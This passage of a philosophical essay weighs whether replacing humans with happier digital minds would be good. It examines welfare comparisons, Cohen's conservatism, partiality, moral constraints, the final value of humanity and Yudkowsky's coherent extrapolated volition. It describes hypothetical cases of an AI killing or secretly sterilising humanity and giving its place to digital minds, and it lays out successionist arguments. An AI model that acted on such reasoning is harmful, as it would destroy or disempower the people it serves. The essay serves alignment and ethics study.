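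Readers of Fun Theory might object that a life without obstacles would be shallow. Shiller agrees that good lives need obstacles, but points out that designers could include them by making artificial beings who die, gamble or usually fail at romance, if that made the beings' lives better. Evolution is unlikely to have given humans exactly the right amount of difficulty, and people do not teach their children to be bad with money to make eventual solvency more meaningful.

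Another objection is that people could improve humans instead of replacing them. Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to build good lives from scratch than to repair bodies that were not designed for repair. Improved humans would still need food and space. This reply is weaker if people care about particular individuals, because a parent whose child is ill wants a cure even if another healthy child would cost less.

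Shiller concludes that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do. He does not claim that anyone has a duty to take part, and he thinks a right to reproductive freedom may allow people to have natural children. His argument requires the cost to existing people to be small, and he argues that the last humans need not be lonely because their artificial children would keep them company. The cost would not be small for someone who badly wanted human grandchildren. Shiller compares such attachment to bias in favour of one's own race or sex.

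### Digital minds might feel nothing

Shiller admits that readers could treat his argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. The most obvious one to reject is that engineers can create conscious minds. If nothing has value without consciousness, the case for replacing humans with machines would fail if no machine could feel anything, just as the hedonistic version would.

Uncertainty about consciousness has a weaker effect. In the table, the eudaimonic population is worth 65,610 if it is conscious, so a 2% chance of consciousness gives it an expected value of 1,312, still above the 1,260 for humans. A society that maximised expected value would replace its people even if it was 98% sure that the replacements would feel nothing. Most people would refuse that gamble, and they would be right to if they could wait for better evidence. But they would have to either stop maximising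 expected value or postpone the replacement, and better evidence might eventually suggest that the machines are conscious.

Some theories of welfare do not require consciousness. Shulman and Bostrom note that a system can have preferences, in the sense that they help explain its behaviour, even if it feels nothing. Yudkowsky, who considers consciousness essential, would not accept such a system as a replacement for humans.

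Shiller calls the appeal to consciousness "a precarious position" for anyone who strongly dislikes his conclusion, because a better understanding of minds could undermine it. The appeal also applies only to machines. Engineers might produce genetically modified animals with better lives than humans have, and few people would doubt that those animals could feel. So the appeal protects humans only while the evidence about machine consciousness is poor and every available replacement is a machine.

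### Humans as one kind among many

In the table, each life adds the same amount of value however many similar lives there are. Richard Yetter Chappell's *Value Holism* (2011) defends the opposite view, that the value of adding a life depends on which other lives exist. On this view, the thousandth variation on a successful design might add less than the first member of a new kind, and humans might be worth keeping because they differ from digital beings.

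Suppose each kind of mind contributes only the square root of its total in the table. A society that spends everything on digital minds then gets a value of √65,610, or about 256. It does best by spending 1.9% of its resources on humans, which raises the value to about 259. Humans survive, but number only 188 instead of 10,000.

If engineers could make a thousand different kinds of digital mind, each as efficient as the one in the table, the best share for humans would fall to about 19 of the million units, less than a fifth of what one human life requires. A richer society could support a few people, but their share would still shrink with every good new kind of digital mind that engineers invented.

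Shiller raises a similar objection to his own proposal, comparing humans to gorillas, giant pandas and blue whales. He replies that humans vary within fairly narrow limits, and that artificial beings could be much more diverse with the same resources. If the species itself had value, he says, keeping "a token number" of humans in small communities would be enough. He also doubts whether it is fair to create people with worse lives for the sake of diversity.

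Digital minds that lived recognisably human lives might fill the role of humans with a tenth of the resources. Anyone who wants to reserve that role for biological humans has to explain what makes biology so valuable. Shiller considers naturalness, which artificial beings lack by definition, but thinks it would be arbitrary to treat it as a chief virtue. Valuing variety can therefore protect the human species, but only if nothing else supplies the same variety with fewer resources. Even then, it does not matter on this view which humans survive.

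### Keeping humans would cost almost nothing

A more reassuring reply is that a rich enough civilisation could look after humans and still devote nearly everything to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that ordinary people might find their compromise, which gives humans 0.01% of resources, at least 90% as good as humans having everything. Digital minds would make the world so much richer that even this tiny share would be enormous by present standards.

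The compromise still loses a little total value. If value grows in proportion to resources, a maximiser who gave humans 0.01% of the galaxies within reach would give up two million galaxies full of excellent lives. Diminishing returns make the loss smaller, but the compromise becomes a gain only if humans contribute something that other minds don't, which is the earlier point about variety.

Value may also not diminish in the way the reply requires. According to *No Easy Eutopia*, the most natural way to limit value is to limit the value of the whole universe. If the universe contains a vast number of alien civilisations, anything Earth adds is a tiny part of the total. Even a curve that eventually flattens is nearly straight over such a small range, so each extra galaxy would be worth about as much as the last. The reply works better if the limit applies only to the value humanity and its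 successors add.

Still, keeping humans would take so few resources that even a weak reason to keep them could be enough. Shulman and Bostrom offer several reasons, including the risk of having the wrong moral theory and the wish to avoid conflict. Someone who gave a 1% chance to a theory that makes humanity's survival extremely important would have good reason to set aside 0.01% of resources for humans. That reason would come from the theory, though, because abundance only makes it easier to keep humans.

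Abundance might not last, either. If digital minds copy themselves whenever they can afford to, their numbers may grow until resources are scarce again. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a government that pays every human and digital mind the same basic income. As the digital population grows, the payment falls below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead divides the money so that everyone benefits equally, most of it goes to digital minds, since the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

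They consider limiting reproduction, as societies would probably do if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They also suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold human rights and property, but are less sure that it is acceptable to design someone's preferences to secure their consent. Another option, which they credit to the philosopher Nicholas Agar, is not to create beings whose claims on resources would be much stronger than ours. All of these policies depend on someone first deciding that humans should keep their share.

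### People are not containers

The last reply is to reject the idea that value passes from one being to another. Singer used that idea to describe total utilitarianism, which treats sentient beings like receptacles for value. If one breaks, nothing is lost as long as another can hold everything that was in it.

Singer accepted this for animals that are not self-conscious, and later for newborn babies, but he denied it for persons because they want to go on living. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart asked why satisfying new people's preferences could not outweigh frustrating those of the person killed. Singer answered that creating a preference is like taking on a debt and satisfying it only repays that debt, so creating contented people cannot make up for a killing.

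McMahan objects that the same accounting would mean that satisfied preferences never add anything good to anyone's life. Singer avoided that result by allowing that pleasure and other goods have value whether or not anyone wants them. But then enough of these goods in new lives could outweigh one person's desire to live, unless that desire always took priority. McMahan argues that if it did, nobody should have children, since every child will have some frustrated desires. So if engineers could fill digital beings' lives with discovery and friendship, Singer's defence of persons would not rule out replacing humans with those beings.

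Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, accepts that treating people as containers for value is perverse but denies that utilitarians have to do it. He imagines a utilitarian who has enough antivenom for only one of two poisoned people. If she sees that either choice leads to the same total welfare and feels indifferent, as if choosing between a $20 bill and two tens, she makes a serious moral mistake, because she treats the two people as interchangeable means to that total.

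Chappell's alternative is "token-pluralistic utilitarianism", which treats each person's welfare as a separate final good. On this view, Connie should want each person to live for that person's own sake, and should feel torn between them. If she later has to harm one person to give another a greater benefit, she still has reason to regret the harm, whereas she would have no reason to regret spending $5 to get $10.

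Token-pluralism corrects the picture of people as containers, but it still allows them to be replaced. A token-pluralist facing the choice in the table would count 10,000 separate reasons to keep the humans and 100,000 to create the digital minds. She would regret the loss of each human but might still choose the digital minds, because Chappell allows greater benefits to outweigh smaller harms. In a discussion of Chappell's *Equal vs Identical Value* (2009), a commenter observed that people may be replaceable without being mere receptacles, and Chappell agreed.

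He does suggest a way to make killing people harder to justify. A utilitarian can count the interruption of a person's plans and projects as bad in itself, as well as the loss of future happiness. That could easily rule out killing someone to make way for a slightly happier substitute. But in the table, the digital population is ahead by 64,350. To offset that lead, each of the 10,000 deaths would have to count for about −6.4, which is 51 times the value of a whole human life. A larger digital population would raise this figure.

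McMahan's view faces the same problem when the number of new lives is large. He thinks the reason to spare an existing person is much stronger than the reason to create a new one, but he concedes that enough good new lives would outweigh it. To rule out replacement in practice, he adds moral constraints on killing, which do not come from any list of goods.

Chappell's view therefore gives some protection in principle to people now alive. Each of them matters separately, and a substitute of equal value does not make up for a death that interrupts someone's plans. But a much better or much larger population could still outweigh them. His view protects the species even less under Shiller's plan, which lets everyone now alive finish their lives and prevents only humans who have not yet been conceived. Chappell thinks that nobody can want such people to exist for their own sakes, because they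 do not exist yet, but that someone could want it for the sake of the world. Someone could want digital children for the same reason, and might expect their lives to be better.

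## Can attachment to existing humans be one of the complex values?

The comparison between humans and digital minds covered only goods that any mind could in principle have. Digital minds might score 0.9 on friendship and discovery, but they can't be the people who are already here. Someone who wants her children to go on living, or who hopes there will still be humans in a thousand years, cares about something the comparison left out.

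The best defence of the complexity view is that care for existing humans is one of the things humans value. If human values are complex, nobody can exclude this one just because it looks parochial. An AI whose goals omitted it would give up existing humans whenever something else scored higher, just as a mind without boredom would give up variety. Omitting it would then be one of the mistakes that the fragility thesis describes.

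Care for existing humans takes several forms, and four cases help distinguish them. In each case, the digital minds are conscious and have better lives than humans, which rules out the objection that they are worthless.

- Killing and replacing: an AI painlessly kills everyone overnight, and digital minds take over.
- Sterilising and replacing: the AI secretly makes everyone infertile. People live out comfortable lives, and digital minds take over as they die.
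- Voluntary dwindling: people who know all the facts, and whom nobody has pressured or manipulated, choose to have fewer and fewer children until no humans are left. Digital minds carry on.
- Coexistence with a shrinking share: ten billion humans stay on Earth indefinitely. The digital population starts at the same size and doubles every century, so after a thousand years humans are just under 0.1% of all minds.

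### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a kind of conservatism that has little to do with party politics. It is a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. He thinks a person who would happily destroy a fine statue to make a slightly better one wrongly treats the statue as a mere vessel for beauty. This resembles the complaint about treating people as containers for welfare, but Cohen extends it to works of art and old institutions.

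Cohen argues that people can value a thing for more than the amount of value in it, either as the particular thing it is or because of its special relation to them. He also considers, more briefly, the idea that people should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything. The resulting bias is not absolute, as *Finding Oneself in the Other* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews) notes. In *The Truth in Conservatism*, Harry (2007) quotes Cohen asking readers not to expect him to say how much weight it should have against other considerations.

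The strength of the bias matters a great deal here, because Cohen's new statue is only somewhat better than the old one, whereas the eudaimonic digital population scored 52 times as high as the human one. If the bias multiplies the value of whatever already exists by some number k, it favors keeping humans only if k is more than 52. The threshold is the same for a richer society, because each unit of resources yields 52 times as much value when digital minds use it, whether humans use all the resources or a ten-thousandth of them. Cohen could deny that cherishing something means multiplying its value, but he would still need to explain how much loss it justifies.

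In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), the philosopher Jacob Nebel supports the basic idea with the Book of Job. God lets Satan destroy Job's wealth and kill his children, and later gives him twice as many animals and ten more children. Nebel argues that Job still has reason to regret the exchange, because new children do not make it better that the old ones died. If humans were killed and replaced, everyone now alive would be in the position of Job's first children.

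In later work, Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, separates three versions of conservatism, which differ in what they would protect.

Cohen's own version gives people a reason to preserve any existing thing that is valuable for its own sake. Nebel objects that nobody has reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, or to prolong a pleasant sensation when a slightly better one could follow it. He also imagines that All Souls, the Oxford college Cohen wanted to preserve, turns itself into a Christian rock label and then gets the chance to change back. Cohen would surely want it to, but his principle favours keeping the label, since the label is what now exists. The principle likewise protects humans only until they are replaced. If an AI had already replaced everyone with digital minds, and bringing humanity back from stored embryos meant losing those minds, the principle would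 favour keeping the digital minds.

The second version, which Nebel takes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, gives people a reason to preserve things they value, if those things are worth valuing. Scheffler thinks that valuing something requires acquaintance with it, so nobody can be attached to digital minds that do not exist yet. Nebel replies that people also have reason to preserve things they do not value, such as other people's religions and wilderness that nobody has seen. This version would also protect a friendless person less than a popular one. Its support for humanity could fade if children grew up more attached to digital companions than to other humans.

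Nebel prefers a third version, on which some things, above all people, have what he calls status-value, meaning they are worth caring about for their own sakes. We have reason to preserve such a thing when, and because, its preservation is good for it. Living longer is usually good for a person, because it makes her life as a whole better. But Nebel accepts the principle, common among philosophers, that coming into existence cannot be better for someone than never existing. Concern for people's good therefore gives no reason to create new people, and the happiness of new digital minds does not make up for anyone's death.

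That is a strong objection to killing and replacing. Whether it covers the other cases depends on whether a species can have a good of its own. Nebel thinks people can reasonably disagree about this. If only sentient beings have a good, sterilisation may harm the people who wanted children, but humanity is not a further victim. He leans towards a broader view, on which things can go well or badly for an ecosystem or a friendship, and presumably for humanity too.

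Even then, lasting longer is not always better for a thing. Nebel suggests that it is bad for a chalk drawing if someone rubs it out early, but not if it fades when the artist meant it to. Sterilising humanity looks like rubbing out the drawing. Dwindling by choice might be more like a conversation reaching its proper end, when everyone has said what they wanted to say.

### Is this only status quo bias?

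Psychologists have found that people tend to favour whichever option they believe is the current one. In an experiment that Nebel describes, people choosing the colour of a new car preferred the colour the experimenters had arbitrarily presented as the status quo. Attachment to existing humans could be the same bias on a larger scale. The blog essay *Against Conservatism About Value* makes this objection to Cohen's principle, saying that it builds status quo bias directly into a theory. The essay also reports that Chappell considers the principle the best objection to utilitarianism he has encountered.

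Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to detect the bias. It involves asking someone who opposes a change in one direction whether she would welcome a change in the other. Many people who oppose raising human intelligence would also oppose lowering it. They seem to think that the present level is about the best possible, which would be a surprising coincidence. Unless they can explain why it is, Bostrom and Ord suspect that they favour it only because it is the present level.

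Nebel lists some explanations that are good enough: the burdens of making the change, uncertainty about the alternative, and the effort of deciding. Critics of the bias reject explanations that appeal only to how long something has existed, or to disliking losses more than missed gains. But if conservatism is true, existence does matter, because a change in either direction would damage existing ways of life. Nebel concludes that a conservative can often pass the test, but he calls this only a partial rescue, because the reason to preserve what exists may not outweigh the reasons to change it.

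The test is hard to apply to replacement because there are hardly any digital minds to remove, so there is no obvious change in the opposite direction. It would be better to ask what people would want if digital minds had come first and someone proposed replacing them with happier humans. People who would keep the digital minds are conservatives in Cohen's sense. People who would bring in the humans care about the human species, whether or not it came first. Both answers are coherent, but they reflect different values, and an AI that learned one instead of the other would behave very differently.

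The charge of bias is somewhat convincing, because the experiments show that people can feel attached to a default for no reason. It is much less convincing in Job's case, because his preference for his first children doesn't come from someone labelling them the current option. The charge seems strongest against an attachment to humanity's present size or dominance. If humans had always been a tenth of the world's minds, few people would demand that they become the majority.

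### Taking one's own side

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery (2025) wrote a post opposing successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AIs to take humanity's place. She objects to replacement because she prefers her own kind, not because of the value of what exists, and she grants that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required biological humans. She would not kill or sterilise her family to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she feels the same way about her species. But she would accept very gradual change if each generation endorsed it.

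She does not claim that everyone should share her preferences. In reply to a comment, she says it would be odd to tell other people to prefer her family to theirs. But she expects most people to agree with her about the survival of the species. People who prefer their own families favor different people, but everyone who now prefers humans to machines favors the same group. That shared preference could therefore have a good deal of influence on an AI built to act on human values.

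Some of her readers were not persuaded. One said that he also had a hardwired urge to hurt people who vigorously opposed him, and worked hard to suppress it. The comparison shows that a preference does not earn respect just by being innate, although love for one's family survives scrutiny far better than a taste for revenge. Another reader asked what "kind" meant, and a third answered that his included people he loved and people who shared a certain enlightenment morality. By that definition, his kind could include a decent and affectionate machine and exclude a cruel human.

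In his posthumous essay "The Human Prejudice", the philosopher Bernard Williams gave a fuller defence of loyalty to the species against the charge that favouring humans is a prejudice like racism. He claims only that humans are important to humans, who are the ones asking the question. He thinks the universe has no point of view from which anything could be important. He imagines benevolent and fair-minded aliens who study humanity and conclude that things would go better without it. Williams thinks "Which side are you on?" is the only question left to ask a human who is thinking of helping the aliens.

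Williams is right that it is strange to assist in one's own removal because a stranger's calculation favors it. But people have asked his question on behalf of nations and races too, often to excuse terrible things. Loyalty to humanity is much easier to defend if it only entitles humans to refuse to be removed than if it is also a reason to enslave digital minds or prevent them from ever existing.

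If humans may favour their own kind, so may digital minds, and one digital mind could put Williams's question to another with equal force. This matters most in the case of coexistence, where humans eventually make up less than a thousandth of the population. Humans' partiality towards each other would then be of little practical use to them unless the digital minds also favoured humans, or held some other value that led them to leave humans alone.

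It is also unclear what partiality implies if humans dwindle by choice. A woman who wants human grandchildren has a reason to regret that her children do not want children. But if everyone stopped caring whether humans continued, nobody's partiality would count against letting the species end.

### Forbidding the killing

Caring about people can also include limits on what anyone may do to them. Soares and Yudkowsky consider wiping out humanity a tragedy "in its own right", and on the If Anyone Builds It page they also object to how it would happen. They would like people to one day build minds that surpass humanity, but say that killing everyone who gets in the way of that plan "sounds like supervillain behavior".

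These are two different objections. A tragedy is a bad outcome that enough good elsewhere could, in principle, outweigh. Calling someone a supervillain suggests that he has done something nobody may do, even to bring about a much better future. Philosophers call a rule against such acts a constraint. For example, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with that patient's organs, even though more people would survive. Because a constraint limits how anyone may pursue good outcomes, it applies whether the digital population would score 52 times as high as the human one or 52 million times.

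Some people think that constraints no longer apply when the stakes are high enough, for instance if killing one person would save a million. Those who want to replace humanity could claim that the stakes are even higher in their case. But people who accept this exception are usually thinking of preventing a catastrophe. They would have to extend it further to permit killing ten billion people who are doing quite well in order to replace them with others who would do better.

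A rule against killing would not stop an AI from sterilising people unless it also covered serious bodily interference without consent, as most people's morality does. In the voluntary dwindling case, nobody breaks any such rule. In the coexistence case, the digital minds would break one only if they took what belonged to humans or coerced them. An AI that would never kill anyone might also let people die in a pandemic, unless it had some other reason to help.

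The If Anyone Builds It page quotes the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who asks whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed everyone. He thinks it is arrogant to assume that the human form should last for ever. A constraint against killing people would address the first point, but it gives no reason to keep the human form. Soares and Yudkowsky do not claim that the human form should last for ever. They want to steer towards a future in which "humans (or our descendants)" live alongside strange new civilisations.

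They also deny that people must choose between protecting those now alive and making the distant future go well, because they think holding off on building superintelligence is best for both. If they are right, nobody now has to decide how many happy machines would justify a killing. But the replacement argument assumes that someone has already learned to build such machines, so it remains unanswered.

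Someone could try to include the constraint in the standard V, which ranks whole histories of the world. Nebel argues that rules about how to act can affect how good an outcome is, and he credits the philosopher Larry Temkin with the idea that a world may be better partly because people in it acted rightly. A history in which the digital minds' makers murder humanity could then rank below one in which the same minds arise peacefully. But enough good features in a history could still outweigh the murder. To keep its full strength, the constraint has to limit what an AI may do in pursuit of V, instead of being one more item in V.

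### Humanity as a thing worth keeping

In 2017 Johann Frick argued that humanity itself has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. He had in mind abilities such as complex language, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, science and a sense of history. On his view, the right response to this value is to keep humanity in existence, not to produce as many humans as possible. Similarly, someone who values tigers for their own sake wants tigers to continue to exist, but doesn't need there to be trillions of them. Frick can therefore explain why extinction would be bad without saying that every possible happy person ought to exist.

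This is the only one of the four forms of care that clearly counts against voluntary dwindling. Frick's argument gives people a reason to regret the end of humanity even if everyone chose it and nobody suffered. It might support better childcare or a request for volunteers, but it doesn't require any particular person to have a child.

However, this protects humanity as a whole and may do little for individuals. An AI that killed everyone except ten thousand healthy people of childbearing age would leave humanity alive, with its languages, science and sense of history. Frick would condemn the killing, but for other reasons.

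If humanity is valuable because of what humans can do, digital successors that do the same things should have the same sort of value. Replacing humans with them would be like replacing Cohen's statue with another fine statue. To object, Frick needs something like Cohen's principle that people should keep the particular valuable things they have. Nebel notes that Frick interprets Cohen's conservatism as a claim about things with non-instrumental value, so the two views fit together well. The combined view gives a reason to keep humanity even if its successors would be just as good, but it also inherits the uncertainty about how much better they would have to be to outweigh that reason.

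### What each form of care protects

| | Killing and replacing | Sterilising and replacing | Voluntary dwindling | Coexistence with a shrinking share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's conservatism | Existing people and the species, unless the gain is too large | The species and its ways of life, with the same limit | The species, weighed against people's choices | Existing people and the species, but not their share |
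| Partiality to one's own kind | Existing people, from the human point of view | The chance of human descendants | Descendants, if people still want them | Some claim to a larger share, which digital minds can match |
| Constraints | Each existing person | People's control of their own bodies | Nothing | People's lives and property, but not their share |
| Final value of humanity | Humanity, but not each person | Humanity | Humanity | Humanity's survival, but not its share |

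A standard that included constraints and the final value of humanity would give humans some protection in every case. It would forbid killing and sterilising people, and it would count the species' disappearance as a loss however it happened. But it would not stop humans from becoming a tiny minority. Only partiality gives a reason to object to that in itself, and it is not obvious that a partial person should object. A father can want his children to have good lives without wanting them to own a fixed percentage of the world's wealth.

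In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) suggest preserving Earth and its vicinity for humans and other existing Earth life, and using the rest of the cosmos to produce as much moral value as possible. A commenter on Panickssery's post would reserve more, giving everything within a billion light years to people with ordinary human values. If the reachable universe extends about ten billion light years, as the same discussion suggests, that region would be a thousandth of its volume.

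People attached to existing humans could accept either arrangement, because both would give them nearly everything they want. Their main worry would be security. As one reader replied, people with ordinary values may not want to risk everything they care about for a small chance of someone else's utopia. A planet of humans with 0.01% of all resources would depend on the restraint of whoever controlled the rest.

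### Starting from a world with people in it

In the same comment thread, a reader, not Panickssery, argued that a well-aligned AI would be very unlikely to replace humanity. On this view, optimising the world means improving it from its current state, which includes humans, rather than replacing everything in it with the best possible contents.

Panickssery was not reassured. She saw no reason to think that her personal preferences, such as having descendants, were connected with "the right thing to do", so an AI that did the right thing might still disappoint her. Someone replied that the right thing probably includes letting her pursue those preferences. Values concern how the whole world develops, so they can include the idea that people belong in it simply because they are already there. Those values need not imply that anyone should create humans in a universe that began without them.

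Any argument that compares two finished worlds and picks the one with the higher score leaves out the starting point, and the best plan can depend on where you start. A landscape architect might never choose to put an old oak in the middle of an empty field, but if the field already has one, a good plan may be to build around it.

But starting from a world that contains humans doesn't protect them by itself. A paperclip maximizer would start there too, and would use them as raw material. For a utilitarian AI, the starting point would matter only because of losses during the transition, and the gains over a long enough future would outweigh those. The architect keeps the oak because she values old trees, or because removing it is expensive. The reader's argument therefore works only if human values already contain something like Cohen's conservatism or a constraint on killing.

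### Does complexity do any of the work?

A critic could make the same objection to the whole defence, that attachment, loyalty and constraints protect humans and the complexity of value adds nothing. Suppose a hedonist accepts one further rule, that nobody may kill a person without that person's consent. Her theory fits into two sentences, but it forbids killing people and replacing them without their consent. A theory with a thousand goods permits this if none of those goods refers to existing humans. Complexity is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for protecting humans.

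The critic is right about the logic, but complexity still makes the attachments easier to defend. People who want to replace humans often ask what deeper principle could justify preferring humans. If human values have no single principle behind them, this demand is unfair, because friendship and novelty could not meet it either. Relatedly, Sass (2021) argues in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that a theory that judges actions by their outcomes can explain many of Cohen's examples if it counts a thing's history, and not just its internal features, as a source of final value. Existing humans have a history that newly made minds would lack, so a long enough list of goods could include it. But it would be one consideration among many, and uploads could claim much of the same history.

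An attachment's complexity doesn't show that it belongs on the list of values to preserve. People have also been attached to their own race and to social hierarchies that put them near the top, and those attachments didn't reduce to a simple principle either. Defenders of the list need a way to keep love of one's children but exclude racism. Yudkowsky proposes to decide by reflection, and attachment to humans might or might not survive it.

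The fragility thesis fits this component of value less well than it first appears. In the earlier comparison of two possible histories, a bonus for humanity's survival put the human world ahead of the machine world by 8.12 billion to 7.29 billion. An AI whose standard left out the bonus would choose the machine world and still achieve 90% of the available value. That loss is real, but far smaller than the near-total loss Yudkowsky describes.

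If the value of a future were a product, with attachment to existing humans as one factor, any future without humans would be worth nothing. But then Yudkowsky's galaxy of incomprehensible strangers would be worthless too. He could instead treat the presence of humans as a bonus, which would make leaving it out a limited mistake, or rely on a constraint that applies regardless of how much the future is worth.

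However, the result about incomplete goals still applies. If a goal omits attachment to humans, the minimum for that value is no humans at all. Anyone who cares about existing humans therefore has a good reason to make sure a powerful AI cares about them too, even if the future would be very good without them.

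## Would human values, after ideal reflection, still favour existing humans?

Yudkowsky's method for separating attachments worth keeping from mere prejudices is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligent AI's first task should be to work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. In the equation V = E(H), CEV is a proposal for E, the process of reflection, and H is the minds of everyone alive. Whether V favours existing humans depends on what the process does to people's attachment to themselves, their families and their species.

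### How the extrapolation works

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, meaning what he would want if he knew the facts, is box B.

Knowing more corrects factual mistakes like Fred's. Thinking faster, which for Yudkowsky includes thinking more cleverly, lets people find better ways to get what they want. Becoming more like the people they wish they were removes desires they would disown. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly to protect other people. The AI finds that Fred really hates Steve, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred, Fred would be horrified by his plan, so the AI does not count it as part of his volition. The AI also has to model how people would influence each other, because nobody develops values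 in isolation.

These conditions do not determine how ideal reflection would affect love of one's own family. Few people wish they loved their children less, but many wish they cared more about strangers. These attitudes conflict only when strangers, or digital minds, need what the children have.

Yudkowsky uses three measures to decide how far the AI should trust an extrapolation. "Spread" measures how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, and "muddle" measures how much they contradict each other. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the wishes to the person as she is now. If the distance is great, she would find them incomprehensible.

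When people's wishes diverge, the AI looks for strong agreement, weighing how strong and clear each wish is as well as how many people share it. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI needs more agreement to steer humanity towards a specific future than to prevent one. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons nobody now could follow. That might not justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

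The same caution would favour existing humans. An 80% chance that our distant future selves would treasure existing humans would justify protecting them, but an equal chance that those selves would want digital minds to replace us would not justify replacement.

However, Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules within two days of writing them. He came to see them as features of a pleasant future that humanity might choose, rather than as fixed parts of the starting process. He worried that if every change required a compromise, people could never make large improvements to the programmers' first design. With strong enough agreement, people might therefore rewrite the whole process, including its caution.

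### What including everyone guarantees

Yudkowsky includes all living humans in the process partly for fairness. He calls the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He also thinks that the six billion people then alive carried the "seed complexity" from which a good future could grow, and that they had a right to make some of the key decisions about that future. The process would take account of their wish to live and to be free.

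An AI that acted on humanity's extrapolated wishes would give people some protection. Its builders could not replace humanity just because they wanted to, and the wishes of people without friends or fame would count too. If people would not, on reflection, want an AI to act on their extrapolated wishes, the system would replace itself with something they did want or shut down. Where humanity's future choices are unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide, which requires people to still exist.

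But including everyone in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) does not guarantee that it will protect them. CEV gives each person something like a vote, so a person's wish to live can still be outvoted. People are safer with this say than with none, but less safe than they would be if their survival were guaranteed.

Yudkowsky would give people more protection against their friends than against a superintelligence. He thinks that if Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, a human friend should accept that, because humans are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of interfering for other people's own good. He says different precautions apply to a superintelligence, which may well predict people better than a friend can.

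Later generations get even less protection, as they would from Russell's machines, because people whom nobody has yet conceived have no minds to extrapolate.

### The case that attachment survives

Soares and Yudkowsky write on the If Anyone Builds It page that most people don't ask what makes humans worth protecting and simply don't want a rogue superintelligence to kill them, their families or their friends. An AI looking for agreement among people should find a wish this common and this strong. For the wish to disappear, reflection would have to remove it from billions of very different minds.

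Some people also endorse a preference for humans after a lot of thought. In *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar, who has written at length about human enhancement, says there is nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman, or even a chimpanzee, but that becoming either would be a mistake given his own values. He also sees nothing wrong with preferring human children to posthuman ones. Some parents might not mind if their children saw them as contemptibly primitive, but others would feel that this ruined the relationship. Agar's preference doesn't depend on underestimating posthumans, so learning more about them would not obviously remove it.

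People are mostly attached to particular people, though, and those people differ from one person to the next. These separate attachments can still add up to protection for everyone. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe each have a family, and that an AI could replace any of the three with a digital family whose members would have better lives. Each person gives 10 points to keeping their own family, 1 point to keeping each of the others, and 3 points to each digital family.

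| | Ana's score | Ben's score | Chloe's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all three families | 12 | 12 | 12 | 36 |
| Replace Ana's family | 5 | 14 | 14 | 33 |
| Replace Ana's and Ben's families | 7 | 7 | 16 | 30 |
| Replace all three families | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |

If the three vote on one family at a time, Ben and Chloe outvote Ana and replace her family. Ben and then Chloe lose their families the same way. Every vote passes by two to one, yet everyone drops from 12 points to 9. An AI that added up the scores would keep all three families, because each has one person who cares about it a great deal. CEV also weighs how strongly people feel, so it might reach the same result.

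The protection weakens as the group grows. With five families, keeping any one of them scores 10 + 4 × 1 = 14 points, while replacing it scores 5 × 3 = 15. With ten billion families, one person's strong attachment would hardly matter beside everyone else's mild preference for digital beings over strangers. If people gave a stranger's family at least as many points as a digital one, adding up the scores would protect everyone, however large the group.

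The scores for five families also imply that Ana would give up her own family to see four others replaced, since she would score 15 if an AI replaced all five and 14 if it kept them all. Hardly anyone would make that choice, because concern for strangers doesn't usually add up this way. If each person's preferences about strangers had a low enough upper limit, personal attachments would count for more.

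Ana, Ben and Chloe could also agree on a rule that nobody may replace a family without its consent. Each would give up a small gain that comes at the others' expense in return for safety from a much larger loss. Reflective people could strongly agree on such a rule even if they disagreed about whose family mattered most.

### The case that it fades

A commenter on Panickssery's post about successionism found it plausible that most humans would endorse some kind of successionist philosophy after reflection. The commenter suggested that people might decide that deliberately creating an unenhanced human was a form of child abuse, because the child would be prone to suffering or have a much worse life than it could have had. The commenter thought Panickssery was right to worry about this if her values were different.

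The prediction seems reasonable. Many parents already feel obliged to prevent serious diseases in their children, and future parents might feel the same about ordinary ageing or depression. But like Shiller's plan, the argument is about which children to create, so it threatens the species more than the people now alive. Enhanced children would still be descendants of humans, so justifying the replacement of humanity with unrelated machines would need a further argument.

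Reflection could also weaken partiality itself. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) asks readers to imagine buying a birthday present for a partner. After countless years of ethical reflection, they might no longer be able to justify giving their partner's interests special importance, and would want to spend the money differently. If reflection can weaken partiality towards a partner, it seems even more likely to weaken a vaguer loyalty to *Homo sapiens*.

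Yudkowsky hopes that reflection will overturn some attachments. He wants CEV to anticipate moral growth, so that people would discover which of today's normal practices will one day seem as terrible as slavery does now. His possible examples include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. He does not mention favouring one's own species, but the same process could expose that as a prejudice too.

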